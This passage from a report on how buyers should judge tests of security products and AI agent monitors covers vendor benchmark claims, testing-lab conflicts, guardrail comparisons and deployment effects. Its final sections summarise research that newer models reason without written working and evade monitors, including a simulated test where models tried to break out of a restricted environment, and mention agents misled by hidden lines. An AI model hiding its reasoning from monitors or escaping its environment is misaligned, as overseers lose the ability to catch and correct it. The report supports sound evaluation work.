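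These explanations are compatible. Making a voluntary test harder or counting false alarms produces better information, but it also gives vendors more reason to stay away. The number of participants fell from about 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. A buyer can't tell whether an absent product would have done badly or its vendor had other priorities. The old scores also remain in circulation, and Palo Alto Networks repeated its 100% claim in the statement announcing its withdrawal.

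A vendor can also use a test's prestige to promote itself without taking the test. *MITRE Cybersecurity Evaluation Reveals Industry-Wide Protection Gaps, VectorCertain Claims 100% Block Rate* (2026), a promotional article, compares the 100% that VectorCertain claims for its own technology with 31%, which it gives as the best block rate in MITRE's 2025 round. VectorCertain did not take part in that round, and its 100% comes from internal testing.

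MITRE has since tried to win vendors back. It set up an advisory council in February 2026 and promised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results" for the 2026 round (MITRE, 2026). A single framework should leave vendors less freedom to invent their own measures, although it may make ranking more tempting. Field Effect (2026), a smaller security company, announced in May that it would take part for a second time.

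The large vendors CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have instead joined a new British test called PIVOT. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) describes PIVOT as a six-month programme in which hackers at the London laboratory SE Labs imitate criminal and state-backed groups. SE Labs follows each attack to its end, so buyers can tell whether a product stopped an intruder or only noticed it. It also gives the evidence to analysts at Gartner and Forrester before publication, which should make exaggerated claims easier to catch. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027.

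### A vault and a screen door

SecureIQLab has not yet published scores from its test of AI firewalls, but on 19 March 2026 it published a comparison of cloud firewalls, which filter traffic to and from a company's rented servers. It ran about 4,500 attacks against the firewalls on identical machines and, unlike MITRE, ranked the products, placing Palo Alto Networks first.

Palo Alto Networks' advertisement, *99.07% vault vs. 64.55% screen door*, compares the company's "security efficacy" score with the group average. The company's longer account (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) gives the runner-up's score as 79.52%. These are large differences on a shared test, and the company is entitled to boast about them.

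Palo Alto Networks' advertising goes beyond the test. The company entered a virtual firewall that runs in the cloud, but a footnote to the advertisement says that the result "directly validates" services that power the company's entire firewall platform, which includes equipment that SecureIQLab didn't test. The firewall also raised no false positives, and the longer account says this ensures that security measures "never interrupt legitimate revenue-generating traffic", which no finite test can show. The firewall's perfect score against 52 evasion techniques also doesn't mean that it would stop every other technique. Even if the 52 were a random sample of all such techniques, the firewall could still miss up to about 6% of the rest.

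There are two sets of original figures. One is in SecureIQLab's press release (2026), and the other, which matches the advertisement, is in *ACFW v2.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report*, the laboratory's page about the test. BriefGlance's *Cloud Firewalls Have a 54-Point Security Gap, Landmark Study Finds* (2026), a news summary from the same day, gives the lowest score in the second set.

| | Press release | Web page, advertisement and news summary |
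|---|---|---|
| Highest security efficacy | 98.5% | 99.07% |
| Lowest security efficacy | 36.3% | 44.81% |
| Gap | 62 points | 54 points |
| Average security efficacy | 66.7% | 64.55% |
| Average against evasion techniques | 48.73% | 48.73% |

SecureIQLab doesn't explain the difference in either place. A missing product can't fully explain it, although only 11 of the 12 enrolled vendors completed testing, because removing a product from a list can't raise the highest score. The average against evasion techniques is the same in both sets, so the laboratory probably combined the same results in two ways rather than rerunning those attacks.

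Palo Alto Networks' own figures support this. The company reports 97.22% on six categories of threat, 100% against evasion techniques and 100% against attacks that follow a break-in. The simple average of the three is 99.07%. If the six categories counted for 54% of the total instead of a third, the result would be 98.5%. This is only an inference, but if it is correct, a change of weights that barely changed the winner's score moved the bottom score by more than eight points. A vendor near the bottom could truthfully quote whichever figure looked better. Laboratories that test agent monitors should publish their weights and correct a press release when the numbers change.

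### When a detection claim is illegal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has applied the law against deceptive advertising to detection products. The following two cases concern claims much like those of monitor vendors, though neither involves an agent monitor.

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that check people for weapons at the entrances of schools and stadiums. According to the FTC's complaint of November 2024, Evolv claimed that its scanners used AI to detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items, and that they were more accurate than metal detectors. The FTC cited cases in which the scanners missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops and water bottles. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past one of the scanners and stabbed another student. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement order bans Evolv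 from misrepresenting what its scanners detect, how often they raise false alarms and what tests have shown. It also required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts, but it imposed no fine.

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, hardly better than a coin toss if half the texts come from each source. Workado had said it developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The FTC's order, which became final in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep that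 evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance.

The Workado order comes closer to what a monitor buyer needs because it puts the burden of proof on the vendor. A monitor tested on chat messages but advertised for agents that move money would raise a similar question. But neither order sets a standard test or a required detection rate, and each binds only one company. The FTC also acts slowly, and its complaint against Evolv came two years after the stabbing. A bank would do better to write the detection rate, the test conditions and a right to cancel into its contract before turning the monitor on.

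## Who tests, who pays and who may publish

The fifth premise is that testers are free to report what they find. That freedom depends largely on agreements they made before the test began. When AV-TEST caught Tencent's antivirus program skipping files, it could withdraw the award and tell the public why, but an accountant who found something similar during a SOC 2 audit could tell only the company and anyone the company showed the report to.

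Laboratories and vendors often call a test "independent". The word can refer to four separate freedoms:

1. to choose which products to test, including those whose vendors would rather stay out;
2. to design the test without needing the vendors' approval;
3. to earn the same whatever the result;
4. to publish the result, good or bad.

Each safeguard protects buyers from a different problem. If vendors decide whether to take part, those with weaker products may decline. If they approve the test design, they may favor attacks that their products handle well. If the tester earns more from good results, scores may gradually rise. If vendors control publication, they may withhold bad results.

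| Tester | Chooses the products | Designs the test | Earns the same whatever the result | Publishes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 auditor | No, the company sets the scope | Partly, within AICPA's criteria and around the company's own controls | On paper, but an unhappy client can hire another firm | No |
| Common Criteria laboratory using a shared profile | No | No, the profile prescribes the tests | On paper, with the same risk | Only in summary |
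| Vendor comparing its product with its rivals' | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless a rival's licence forbids it |

The vendor in the last row has three of the four freedoms, but few buyers would trust it more than the auditor, because the auditor can lose a professional licence. A tester with all four freedoms can still get the answer wrong.

### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a test

NSS Labs, the laboratory behind the 2026 test of AI protection systems, has spent much of its history fighting vendors over these freedoms. In early 2017 it was preparing a public comparison of programs that protect computers from attack. CrowdStrike, which thought NSS Labs' earlier private testing of its Falcon program was poor, declined to take part, but NSS Labs included Falcon anyway.

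CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February and asked a federal court in Delaware to block publication of its test results. The court refused on 13 February and NSS Labs published the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*. NSS Labs gave CrowdStrike's Falcon a "caution" rating. The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017) treated the ruling as a defeat for a company trying to suppress a review.

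NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled in 2019, and NSS Labs withdrew its results for Falcon. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* quotes NSS Labs' statement that the testing was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". TechTarget reported that NSS Labs also apologised. A laboratory could easily make the same configuration mistake when testing an agent monitor that has optional checks, such as Microsoft's.

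Because the settlement was confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the retraction was due to the evidence and how much to the bargaining. CrowdStrike's refusal to take part may have made the mistake more likely, since a vendor that cooperates can check the settings before the attacks begin. The court's decision protected the laboratory's freedom to publish, but for about two years readers had a rating that the laboratory later retracted.

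CrowdStrike called NSS Labs a "pay-for-play" business. NSS Labs did not charge vendors for its group tests, but it sold private tests to vendors and the group reports to readers, so a vendor could reasonably worry that paying clients would get better treatment. Anup Ghosh, the head of CrowdStrike's competitor Invincea, disagreed. He told SecurityWeek that NSS Labs was good at imitating real attacks and that vendors should use several reputable testers, though Invincea had just done well in the test that CrowdStrike was trying to stop.

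### The antitrust suit of 2018

In May 2018 a majority of AMTSO's members adopted a common testing protocol. To comply, a laboratory had to notify AMTSO and publish a detailed plan before testing, so that vendors could point out problems. NSS Labs voted against the protocol. In the suit it filed that September, NSS Labs listed three other testers that had spoken out against the protocol, among them AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Files Antitrust Suit Against Symantec, CrowdStrike, ESET, AMTSO*.

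The suit named CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO. NSS Labs alleged that the vendors had agreed to deal only with testers that followed the protocol, which would be a group boycott. Its chief technology officer, Jason Brvenik, said that "if a product is good enough to sell, it's good enough to test". NSS Labs also said the boycott had cost it money because it could not charge as much for a report that left out some of the market. So its income depended on the first freedom, choosing which products to test, as well as on the fourth.

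The defendants denied all this, and SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry* gives their replies. CrowdStrike accused NSS Labs of obtaining products "through fraudulent means" and pointed out that it took part in tests by AV-Comparatives, SE Labs and MITRE. ESET's Tony Anscombe had complained months earlier that NSS Labs failed to correct all the errors in its 2017 results after promising to do so. AMTSO noted that an NSS Labs employee had sat on the working group that wrote the protocol. AMTSO's president, Dennis Batchelder, said the protocol ruled out secret advantages for vendors that paid more.

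Advance notice helps a laboratory avoid mistakes like the one NSS Labs made with Falcon. But vendors have a great deal of control over how laboratories test their products if they can outvote testers when writing the rules and then turn away any tester that doesn't follow them. Whether this was illegal depended on whether the vendors had agreed to act together or had each decided independently.

The US Justice Department addressed the narrower question of whether AMTSO qualified for a legal exemption. American law treats some agreements, including certain boycotts, as illegal "per se", meaning that a court condemns them without weighing their effects. Standards bodies are exempt from this rule if their procedures balance the interests involved. The department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) argued that AMTSO should have to prove that it qualified, and noted AMTSO's own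 admission that vendors outnumbered testers. It added that even a 70% voting threshold doesn't protect the minority when one group holds most of the votes. The department took no position on whether there had been a boycott.

The court dismissed the complaint in August 2019 because it failed to state a legal claim. NSS Labs filed an amended version in October and dropped it on 3 December, the day before its answer to a second motion to dismiss was due. That account comes from WSGR, the law firm that represented Symantec. NSS Labs (2019) stressed in its announcement that it had withdrawn the case "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again. No court heard evidence on whether the vendors had conspired.

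The case still matters for agent monitors because AMTSO wrote the 2026 guidelines for testing them. One of its rules is that a product shouldn't lose marks for attacks its vendor never claimed to cover. There are legitimate arguments for this rule, but buyers should know that vendors hold most of the votes in AMTSO, and one would expect such a body to favor it.

NSS Labs closed on 15 October 2020, a year after a private equity firm bought it. SecurityWeek reported that the company blamed the pandemic. Its founder, Vikram Phatak, later acquired some of its assets and reopened it in July 2025 with its partners and executives as owners.

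### Licences that forbid testing

NSS Labs also objected to the vendors' licence terms. According to TechTarget's *NSS Labs lawsuit takes aim at CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET*, Phatak criticised CrowdStrike as one of many vendors whose contracts barred testing a product without permission. NSS Labs alleged that some licences also stopped customers from lending their copies to a tester.

Software companies have used such terms for decades. People in the database industry call them DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, an academic whose published benchmarks in the 1980s annoyed Oracle. Some clauses ban all comparative testing, some allow customers to test but not to publish the results, and some apply only to competitors.

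A vendor that can veto publication can see its score before deciding whether to allow it. Suppose a laboratory tests ten monitors, which stop 50%, 55%, 60% and so on up to 95% of attacks, and every vendor vetoes a result below 80%. Readers will see four products with an average of 87.5%, although the average for all ten is 72.5%. Every published number is accurate, but a buyer who assumes that the six missing products are about as good as the published ones will greatly overestimate them, because they average 62.5%.

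A ban on lending copies stops customers from helping a laboratory check whether the vendor gave it a special version.

Vendors have a reason to want some control over what testers publish, because a careless or hostile tester can publish misleading results. Amazon's terms for its cloud services, which include Bedrock Guardrails, have for years let customers publish benchmarks if they disclose everything needed to repeat them and accept that Amazon may benchmark their products in return. These conditions address careless testing without giving Amazon a veto.

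Vendors have found it hard to prevent published tests of filters that anyone can use with an online account. Lakera Guard and the filters from Amazon and Microsoft all appear in comparisons by outsiders, including competitors. Vendors can more easily prevent such tests of platforms that they sell only after several meetings. A bank that buys one of these platforms should read the licence before its trial and negotiate the right to test the product, bring in an outside laboratory and share the results with other banks.

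### What happens when the tested party pays

The best evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. In the control group, each plant chose and paid its own auditor as usual. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

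Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was actually above it. Plants in that group also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they could no longer count on auditors to report false readings.

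The same conflict of interest exists wherever a monitoring vendor picks and pays its auditor or laboratory. The clustering below the limit could have an equivalent in any scheme with a pass mark. If a profile required monitors to stop 95% of attacks and vendors chose their own laboratories, buyers should be suspicious of many scores of 95% and 96%.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. A plant that failed its audit could face action from the regulator, while a monitoring vendor risks only some sales. An emissions reading is also easier to repeat than a monitor test is to check. A second laboratory that reran the same attacks would discover invented results, but not that the first had chosen easy attacks. Because the trial changed several things at once, it also can't show that central payment would work without the repeat measurements.

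No regulator assigns testers to agent monitors, but buyers could jointly hire one. Six banks that each tried out the same six products would run 36 trials in total. If they pooled their money, one laboratory could run just six, and the banks paying it would want to know which products are bad.

A second line of evidence concerns who applies for a certificate. *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined websites that displayed privacy seals to reassure visitors. It checked these sites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. TRUSTe did little checking, so a dubious site could get the seal easily and had more to gain from it than a site people already trusted.

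The seal probably didn't make any site worse, and nearly 95% of the sites that carried it were fine. The ratings also covered dangers that a privacy seal was not meant to cover. Seals from BBBOnline, a stricter rival, were a modestly good sign. Likewise, a certificate for agent monitors that any vendor can get by filling in a form will appeal most to vendors with no better evidence, whereas one that requires a monitor to pass a hard test should attract vendors with good monitors. SOC 2 reports are less exposed to this problem because corporate buyers ask nearly every vendor for them.

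### Who pays for the 2026 tests

SecureIQLab says that its test of AI firewalls is non-commissioned and that it funds its tests entirely itself. It chooses which vendors to invite, and its plan allows it to buy a product if the vendor doesn't volunteer. It followed the kind of protocol that NSS Labs had fought. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) records that the lab posted its plan, notified vendors on 23 March and started on 4 April. On paper, SecureIQLab has the first two freedoms and most of the fourth.

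The third is less secure. SecureIQLab sells vendors the right to advertise their results, and a vendor with a poor score has little reason to buy it. Suppose a test costs the laboratory $600,000 and it charges each vendor $60,000 for the rights. It will break even only if ten vendors like their results enough to advertise them. The laboratory therefore benefits from a test on which many products look good, though not from favouring any particular vendor. But nobody would pay to advertise a score from a laboratory that gives everyone high marks. SecureIQLab seems willing to publish embarrassing results, since the lowest score in its cloud firewall test was below 50%.

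SecureIQLab's opt-out rules slightly limit its freedom to publish. A vendor may ask to withdraw if its product is out of scope or not yet on general sale, or if SecureIQLab decides that publication would not serve the public interest. Vendors can ask until the end of the dispute phase, by which time they have seen their preliminary scores. A vendor that withdraws after testing appears in the report as "Tested, not published". The label is a good idea because readers at least learn that a result exists. SecureIQLab could improve it by adding the reason for the withdrawal, since "public interest" could cover almost anything.

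Keysight Technologies, the lead partner in NSS Labs' programme, supports both the development and the running of the test. Keysight's business is test equipment, and it was not among the AI firewall vendors that SecureIQLab considered, so it has no obvious reason to favour one vendor. By contrast, Amazon, F5 and Microsoft, which developed white papers with NSS Labs (2026), all sell guardrails, and one of the papers advises buyers on what to ask when they draw up a shortlist. These companies know the technology well, but they are unlikely to suggest questions that would expose the weaknesses of their own products.

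It is unclear from the announcements of the AI test who pays when NSS Labs tests a particular product. The relaunched company sells confidential tests to buyers, service providers and vendors, and offers vendors data to "support credible claims in a competitive market" (NSS Labs, 2025). It is also the testing partner of CyberRatings.org, a non-profit that publishes results for free. Phatak has been chief executive of both, so the non-profit is not much of an outside check on NSS Labs.

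The partnership does publish poor results. In November 2025 it reported that seven enterprise firewalls scored between 46.37% and 99.59% for security effectiveness, and it rated Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks "Caution". Publication led both companies to fix the weaknesses, and they regained a "Recommended" rating within three weeks.

Results for single products are harder to interpret. In June 2026 NSS Labs announced that Zscaler's web filtering service had scored 98.85% on an early version of a new test, and said that evaluations of other vendors would follow. Until then, buyers can't tell whether 98.85% is unusual. If vendors can commission confidential tests and release only the good results, buyers also can't tell how many other vendors have taken the test without publishing their scores. NSS Labs could solve this problem for its AI test by stating in each report who paid and by listing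 every product it has tested, even if the score stays private.

### When a contestant writes the test

Neither laboratory has reported results yet, and much of the published evidence comes from companies and developers testing their own tools against others. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025), by staff at Enkrypt AI, compares the company's guardrails with products from Microsoft, Amazon and others, and presents this as a study of the trade-off between security and usability. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by staff at Beijing Caizhi Tech, which makes DKnownAI Guard, is the most useful example to examine closely because it includes enough information to check.

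Li and colleagues drew 1,018 prompts at random from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests. Reviewers then went through them and decided that 166 posed no real threat. The researchers sent all the prompts to four products and compared the verdicts with the reviewers' labels:

| | DKnownAI | Lakera | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught, of 852 | 822 (96.5%) | 812 (95.3%) | 743 (87.2%) | 715 (83.9%) |
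| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged, of 166 | 16 (9.6%) | 21 (12.7%) | 17 (10.2%) | 24 (14.5%) |
| All prompts flagged, of 1,018 | 838 | 833 | 760 | 739 |

DKnownAI narrowly came first on both measures. It wrongly flagged one prompt fewer than Amazon's filter, so a single changed label would have produced a tie. It caught ten more harmful prompts than Lakera, but whether that lead is luck depends on how many harmful prompts both products missed, which Li and colleagues don't report. If Lakera missed all 30 of the prompts that DKnownAI missed, plus ten more, two equally good products would rarely produce that result by chance. If they missed entirely different prompts, DKnownAI caught 40 that Lakera missed and Lakera caught 30 that DKnownAI missed, and two equally good products would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time.

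The relabelling deserves scrutiny because it gave researchers from one of the competing vendors control over the right answers. Under the original labels, all 1,018 prompts were harmful, and the last row of the table would be the score. DKnownAI would still be first, but it would lead Lakera by five prompts instead of ten. The new labels may well be better, and Li and colleagues describe assigning them before the products ran, which is the right order. But nothing indicates that the reviewers came from outside the company or shows how often two of them agreed.

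Li and colleagues also decided what counted as a block. They counted any severity above zero for Microsoft's filter, the most sensitive threshold possible, which would tend to increase its false positives. They counted only high-confidence detections for Lakera's, which would tend to lower its catch rate. Each choice is defensible, but both vendors might have chosen differently. Li and colleagues interpret the false positives unevenly, first attributing them to the difficulty of the prompts "rather than a deficiency in the guardrails themselves", then concluding that Microsoft's reflect "a common deficiency" in such products.

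None of this suggests that they rigged the result. Lakera's two rates here are close to its prompt injection rates in the independent *BELLS-O* comparison, although the prompts were different. The larger limitation is that the test used single prompts from public collections, which any of the vendors could have trained on. No agent did any work either, so the test can't show which product would stop an agent from sending out a customer table.

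Some developers compare their tools with weak alternatives. *AgentTrust* (2026) introduces a tool that checks an agent's actions before they run, and reports that the tool missed 5.4% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe ones. One alternative was a list of 50 handwritten patterns, which missed 88.4% of the actions it should have blocked. Another was NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's framework for controlling conversations, which blocked 96.2% of safe actions, including routine commands such as `git status`. Customers wouldn't use a product that blocked nearly everything, so this figure probably reflects the test setup more than NeMo itself. The researchers also dropped Llama Guard from the standard comparison because they couldn't reach its hosting service from mainland China. That reason is innocent, but Llama Guard would have been a more relevant comparison than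 the list of patterns.

A vendor can also write the standard used to compare it with its rivals. JamJet's developer created AgentBoundary, a specification for "receipts" that record which tool an agent used and with what data, who approved the action and under which policy, and whether it worked. For *I tested 4 AI agent-governance tools against an open spec* (Prakash), the developer wrote software to translate each rival's records into this format and ran 40 checks. JamJet's reference version passed all 40. Microsoft's tool passed 17, LangSmith's 15, Anthropic's 12 and Cloudflare's 5.

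These numbers don't rank the products as monitors, because the checks cover what a record contains, not whether anything caught a theft. Prakash acknowledges this, declines to rank the tools, and notes that Cloudflare's is a human-approval system that was never meant to produce such records. A test derived from one product's design will give that design full marks and may give no credit for a better one. Microsoft's log, for example, has a stronger defence against tampering than JamJet's own, but it passed fewer than half of the checks.

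JamJet's openness partly makes up for this. Anyone can run the checks in about a minute, and all four vendors were invited to correct their results. Publishing the work also exposed a bug that JamJet's perfect score had not revealed. After a reader asked how the specification converted records into a standard form, Prakash discovered that JamJet's Python code didn't use the recommended method, and fixed it. Prakash also admits that the score of 40 out of 40 is "the implementation grading itself".

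DKnownAI's comparison would be much more convincing if the company published all 1,018 prompts with every product's verdict, had outsiders label the prompts without seeing those verdicts, and let each rival choose its own settings. It could also invite Lakera to supply half of a new set of attacks. A vendor would naturally pick attacks that its own product handles well, so each product should win on its own vendor's half. If one product won on both halves, a buyer could believe the result even though neither tester was independent.

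## Whether a result holds in the buyer's deployment, and for how long

Even an honest test by an independent laboratory covers only one monitor watching one agent at one time. The bank that reads the report has a different agent, and may read it months later. The sixth premise, that results hold in the buyer's own deployment, can therefore fail because a result doesn't carry over to another setting or because it goes out of date in the same one.

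If a laboratory tested Alder's monitor on the bank's own email agent in March, the result applies to the bank's deployment, but it may no longer hold by June if the bank has replaced the agent's model. A test of Birch's monitor on a coding agent that never changes may stay accurate for years, but its result never applied to email agents.

### How the setting changes a score

| | In the laboratory | At the bank | Likely effect |
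|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Answers one email at a time | Works through 100 emails in one run | The monitor may miss an action that looks harmful only in light of earlier steps |
| Model | Writes out its plans | Writes little before it acts | A monitor that reads reasoning has less to go on |
| Tools | A mail program | A mail program, a code editor and other companies' services | Data can leave by routes the monitor doesn't inspect |
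| Permissions | Can read 50 invented records | Can read the whole customer table | Each miss does far more damage |
| Data | American customers and everyday messages | Spanish customers and fraud warnings that quote real scams | The monitor may overlook Spanish identity numbers and flag the warnings |

Wider permissions for the agent may make a monitor riskier to rely on, even if the monitor's miss rate stays the same. Narrower permissions can reduce that risk. If the bank's agent can't write to outside addresses, some attacks will fail whether or not the monitor catches them.

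Differences like these can greatly change test results. The filter Qwen3Guard caught nearly all the harmful requests in one test but missed most of the harmful agent runs in another. The choice of attacks also matters. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful test attacks, depending on how testers generated them. It also reports that nobody has a reliable way to show that such attacks represent real ones.

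When monitors inspect different things, a new setting is unlikely to lower all their scores by the same amount, so the bank may not be able to rely on the ranking.

### Adjusting for the mix of work

A buyer can correct for one difference, the mix of work, if the laboratory publishes its results by category. Here are invented results for two kinds of work, with the overall rates at two banks whose attacks are spread in the same proportions as their traffic:

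| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on email work stopped | 96% | 88% |
| Attacks on coding work stopped | 80% | 94% |
| Overall at a bank with 80% email and 20% code | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Overall at a bank with 20% email and 80% code | 83.2% | 92.8% |

The calculation multiplies each category's rate by its share and adds the results:

overall rate = (email share × email rate) + (code share × code rate)

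Alder is better for the first bank and Birch for the second. The two products perform equally well when email accounts for about 64% of attacks. A laboratory that weighted the two categories equally would publish 88% for Alder and 91% for Birch, and the first bank would wrongly choose Birch.

Attacks may not be distributed the way traffic is, however. Outsiders can email a bank's salespeople much more easily than they can reach its code, so a bank could do 90% of its agent work in code and still receive 70% of its attacks by email. If it weighted the detection rates by traffic, it would choose Birch, by 93.4% to 81.6%. It should weight them by share of attacks instead, which puts Alder slightly ahead, by 91.2% to 89.8%.

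False positive rates do need to be weighted by traffic, because false alarms come from legitimate work. The bank can get those weights from its logs, but it has to guess the mix of attacks. The break-even point makes this easier, since the bank only has to decide whether email probably accounts for more than 64% of attacks.

Reweighting also has limits that better guesses won't remove. If the laboratory ran only 50 attacks on coding work and Alder stopped 40, its true rate in that category could be anywhere from about 66% to 90%, and a bank that uses its agents mostly for coding would be relying heavily on that uncertain number. The method also assumes that the rate within each category is the same at the bank as in the laboratory. If the bank's email agent has tools or data that the laboratory's didn't, the 96% may be wrong for the bank.

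### Singapore's tests of working applications

The alternative is to test in the buyer's own setting. Singapore tried this in its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 organisations using generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Each application had to be live or intended to go live, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the language model in it.

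The testers rarely used off-the-shelf test sets, except to check public-facing applications for offensive or dangerous content. Most often they made test data for the particular use, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of unusual situations. The AI Verify Foundation says a general test of a model isn't enough because a hospital may tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk, and because an application connects its model to data and other systems that can fail on their own. The foundation also advises testers to examine the steps between input and output, which it considers necessary for agents.

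The pilot recorded what practitioners did, so it is good evidence that they found public tests a poor fit. It doesn't establish how far off a public test's score would have been. It also covered AI applications in general, only some of which were agents, and didn't cover the products that monitor them. But the conclusion of a session at a later AI Verify Foundation event was that companies can't "copy-paste" guardrails, which are closely related to monitors, and have to tailor them to the context. A successor programme that opened in July 2025 continues to match companies with testers, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

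The foundation's parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), drew on the pilot for its testing guidelines. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) rejects a single baseline for all applications, but says a public benchmark can be a common reference point for similar applications if it represents their setting. For data leaks, IMDA recommends no public benchmark, because the sensitive data differ from one application to the next. A bank that mainly wants to protect its customer table will therefore have to build much of the test itself. For prompt injection, IMDA lists several benchmarks, including one from the vendor Lakera, as reference points that may need adapting.

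Testing in context makes results hard to compare, since nobody can rank the results of 17 tailored tests. The bank could keep some comparability and still test in context by using a shared laboratory test to choose two finalists, then running both on its own agents with the same cases.

The bank could do much of the second step with little effort by running Alder's and Birch's monitors on its live traffic for two weeks, letting both send alerts but not block anything. It could check a random sample of each monitor's alerts to learn how many false alarms to expect. Alerts that only one monitor raised would also reveal some of the other's misses. The bank would still have to stage attacks to estimate the miss rates, because nobody would know about the harm that both monitors missed.

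### What puts a result out of date

A new version of the monitor can invalidate a result, and a vendor that runs its monitor as a cloud service can update it without the customer noticing. A policy change or a new model in the agent can also invalidate a result. If an administrator raises the threshold because of complaints about false alarms, the monitor's published miss rate no longer applies. A new model changes both the actions the monitor has to judge and the attacks that get past the model's own refusals. Attackers also learn what a monitor catches and change their methods, so its miss rate can rise even if neither the vendor nor the bank changes anything.

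The NIST report by Rao and colleagues covers measuring all kinds of AI systems after release, but many of the difficulties it describes also apply to agent monitors. Participants in its 2025 workshops found it hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before switching them on. They also asked how to tell when a model has become stale, which is hard because the correct answers needed to calculate an error rate often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. They expected long agent tasks to be especially expensive to monitor.

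One paper that Rao and colleagues cite warns that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". The workshops and literature did not settle how often to re-evaluate a system, what should trigger a re-evaluation, or how to apply a validation from one setting to another.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

A change of agent model has become a particular concern. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes how researchers tracked the properties that make this possible when testing frontier models before release. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

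One reason is that models can do more without writing down their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. Monitors that see only actions also did worse with recent models in a simulated test.

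In the simulated test, researchers told the models to try to break out of a restricted environment. The results therefore apply less to the salesperson's email agent, which a hidden line may mislead but which usually has no reason to conceal what it does. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitors useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

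In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first, solving problems without writing out the reasoning, improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture. The second, controlling what the written reasoning contains, can improve with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

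Upgrading the agent's model can therefore reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose Alder's monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and stops 95 of 100 attacks. It recognises 25 of those only from the reasoning. Birch's monitor reads only actions and stops 85. The bank then moves to a model that writes out much less reasoning, which no longer reveals 20 of those 25 attacks. If the actions stay the same, Alder's monitor now stops 75 attacks and Birch's still stops 85. Neither vendor has changed its product, and the old test report is still accurate about the old model.

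The bank might well make such an upgrade, because newer models are better at the work. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as both better-performing and harder to monitor.

An old score can also understate how well a new model can be monitored. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. A retest is therefore useful even when the buyer doesn't expect a worse score.

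### Ways to keep a result current

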